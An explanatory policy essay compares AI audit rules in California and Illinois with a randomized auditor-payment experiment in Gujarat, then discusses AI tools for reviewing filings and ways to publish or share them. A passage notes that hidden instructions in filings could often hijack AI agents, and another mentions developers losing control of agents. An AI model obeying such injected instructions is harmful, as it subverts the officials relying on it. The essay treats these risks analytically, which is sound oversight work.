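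Auditors may not assess their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the company during the previous year. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law only bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they could begin negotiating as soon as it ends. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

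The Chamber of Commerce and three other industry groups complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and resources. That is a serious objection to making audits compulsory immediately, but companies have little reason to become AI auditors if nobody has to hire them. Governor Newsom says he has since told state agencies to speed up their work on both laws. If legislators adopt the state's November recommendations, developers will have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in January 2028, a year before California's register has to open.

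### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Both California laws let developers choose and pay their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions.

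The system's existing rules looked strict. The regulator checked auditors' qualifications every two years, limited how many factories each team could audit, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. It could also ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without doing all the work.

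The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them into a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors whose measurements were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

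The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories still in the old system to check how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors at these factories falsely reported 29 percent of the readings as meeting the pollution limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings.

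Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations at factories in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

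Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show whether a central fund would have worked without the repeat measurements. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the results, and one whose results were checked could still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories chose their own auditors.

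| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | The experiment | California's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| Does someone repeat part of the work? | Not routinely | Yes, 20 percent of readings | The laws do not require it |
| Who must receive the report? | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | The developer |

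California's rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors won't necessarily invent results, because they may care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did, and a frontier developer may want to know about its model's flaws. But a verifier that depends on a few large clients has a strong reason not to upset any of them. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't remove that reason, because a dissatisfied developer can hire someone else the next year.

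A state could instead collect a fee from every large developer, assign verifiers itself, and pay them from those fees. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, similarly suggests pooled or government funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. The arrangement would also reduce developers' control over what evaluators may see. OpenAI, for example, chose the period that METR's researchers could study after the Hugging Face break-in.

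Repeating an auditor's work would be harder in AI than in pollution control, because skilled testers may honestly disagree about how easily a model's safeguards fail, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results. A regulator could start with questions that have clearer answers, such as whether the company ran the tests it described and whether its graders marked the replies correctly. In the invented water plant test, the graders wrongly marked 40 of 1,000 replies as harmless. If a second grader reread a random sample of 100 replies, the sample would have about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of those mistakes.

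Random assignment also requires enough verifiers to choose from. If only three organisations can test a frontier model and two of them already work for the developer, the state is left with one candidate. Developers would want to know that an assigned verifier could protect their secrets, so the state would have to check each verifier's security before assigning it.

### AI tools for reading filings

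AI could help a small office with routine work. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a tool called Elsa to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help review plans for trials. The next month, CNN reported that employees had found that Elsa's output cited studies that didn't exist and misrepresented real ones. The agency said that using it was voluntary. Reviewers would have to check every sentence of a summary to avoid repeating an error in an official decision, so they may save little time.

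Newer models are much better, but they still find it difficult to judge safety work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. An AI model wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, while researchers would have agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time.

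Guessing would score 50 percent, and each model's margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance.

Reviewing a filing differs from choosing between research proposals because an official often has to answer narrower questions, such as whether a company dropped a test it promised or changed a definition since the last quarter. TASTE did not measure how well models answer such questions, and they may be much better at this. Its results are a stronger reason not to let a model decide whether a company's argument for releasing a product is convincing than not to use one for these narrower checks.

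In the same study, the estimated agreement among researchers was only 53 percent before discussion. It rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues used only post-discussion scores in which the researchers felt confident. Some of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. A regulator could have two people read each important filing separately and then compare notes, but this would be difficult in an office with only two people.

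Using AI also creates a conflict of interest, because the best models come from the companies that send the filings. A regulator would not want to send OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic's servers, or ask a developer's model to assess that developer's own safety report. The regulator could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, though the results would be somewhat worse. It would also have to guard against hidden instructions in a filing, since federal testers found that such instructions could often hijack an AI agent.

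These problems matter less if AI only helps officials decide what to read first. A tool could compare each new filing with the previous one and show officials the passages that changed. Officials could test it by deleting information from old filings and counting how many of the omissions it found. They should still read some filings that the tool ranked low, because otherwise they would not learn what it was missing.

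### Publishing part of a filing

Publication adds readers whom the regulator doesn't have to pay. A government can publish redacted filings, delay their release, or publish combined figures from several companies.

Redaction works best if the company prepares a public version when it files and gives a reason for each passage it removes. The regulator then has to check the redactions but doesn't have to make them all itself. Scott Gottlieb said the work of making redactions had kept the FDA from releasing its rejection letters. Companies may remove anything embarrassing and call it a trade secret. Under Anthropic's framework, an independent evaluator would read the full text and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they hid anything important. A regulator with few staff could use such an evaluator to find the redactions worth challenging.

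Delayed publication suits information that becomes less sensitive with time. If a filing describes a way around a safeguard, the regulator could publish it after the company has fixed the flaw, though the same attack may still work on other companies' models. A trade secret about a training method may lose much of its value once rivals have found better methods. But instructions for making a weapon may never be safe to publish. Legislators should set any publication timetable before companies file, since a government that breaks a promise of secrecy may owe them compensation for their trade secrets.

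Combined figures can be published much sooner. A regulator might report the total number of times developers lost control of an agent in the last quarter. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would require the federal testing centre to publish regular summaries of independent audit findings across the industry.

A total can still reveal confidential information when few companies contribute to it. If two developers report 30 incidents between them, the one that reported 10 can work out that its rival reported 20. The regulator could avoid this by publishing a range, or by waiting until more companies had incidents of that kind. Officials and voters could still see from the less precise figure whether the problem was growing, although customers could not see which company to avoid.

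Governments can also share filings with one another without publishing them. A regulator that cannot test a model could ask one that can to test it. Two regulators could also check whether a company had told them the same thing, as Illinois officials once did with chemical companies.

A shared filing is only as safe as the least secure office that holds it. Public records laws also differ, so a document exempt from disclosure in one state might not be exempt in another. An agreement could require the recipient to follow the sender's secrecy rules and limit who may read the file. Where the law forbids sharing, a regulator can ask the company for permission. Competition authorities reviewing the same merger often do this, and companies often agree because they want a quick and consistent decision. A frontier developer has less to gain from agreeing while no regulator has to approve its model,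 so legislators may have to require it to send the same filing to each government.
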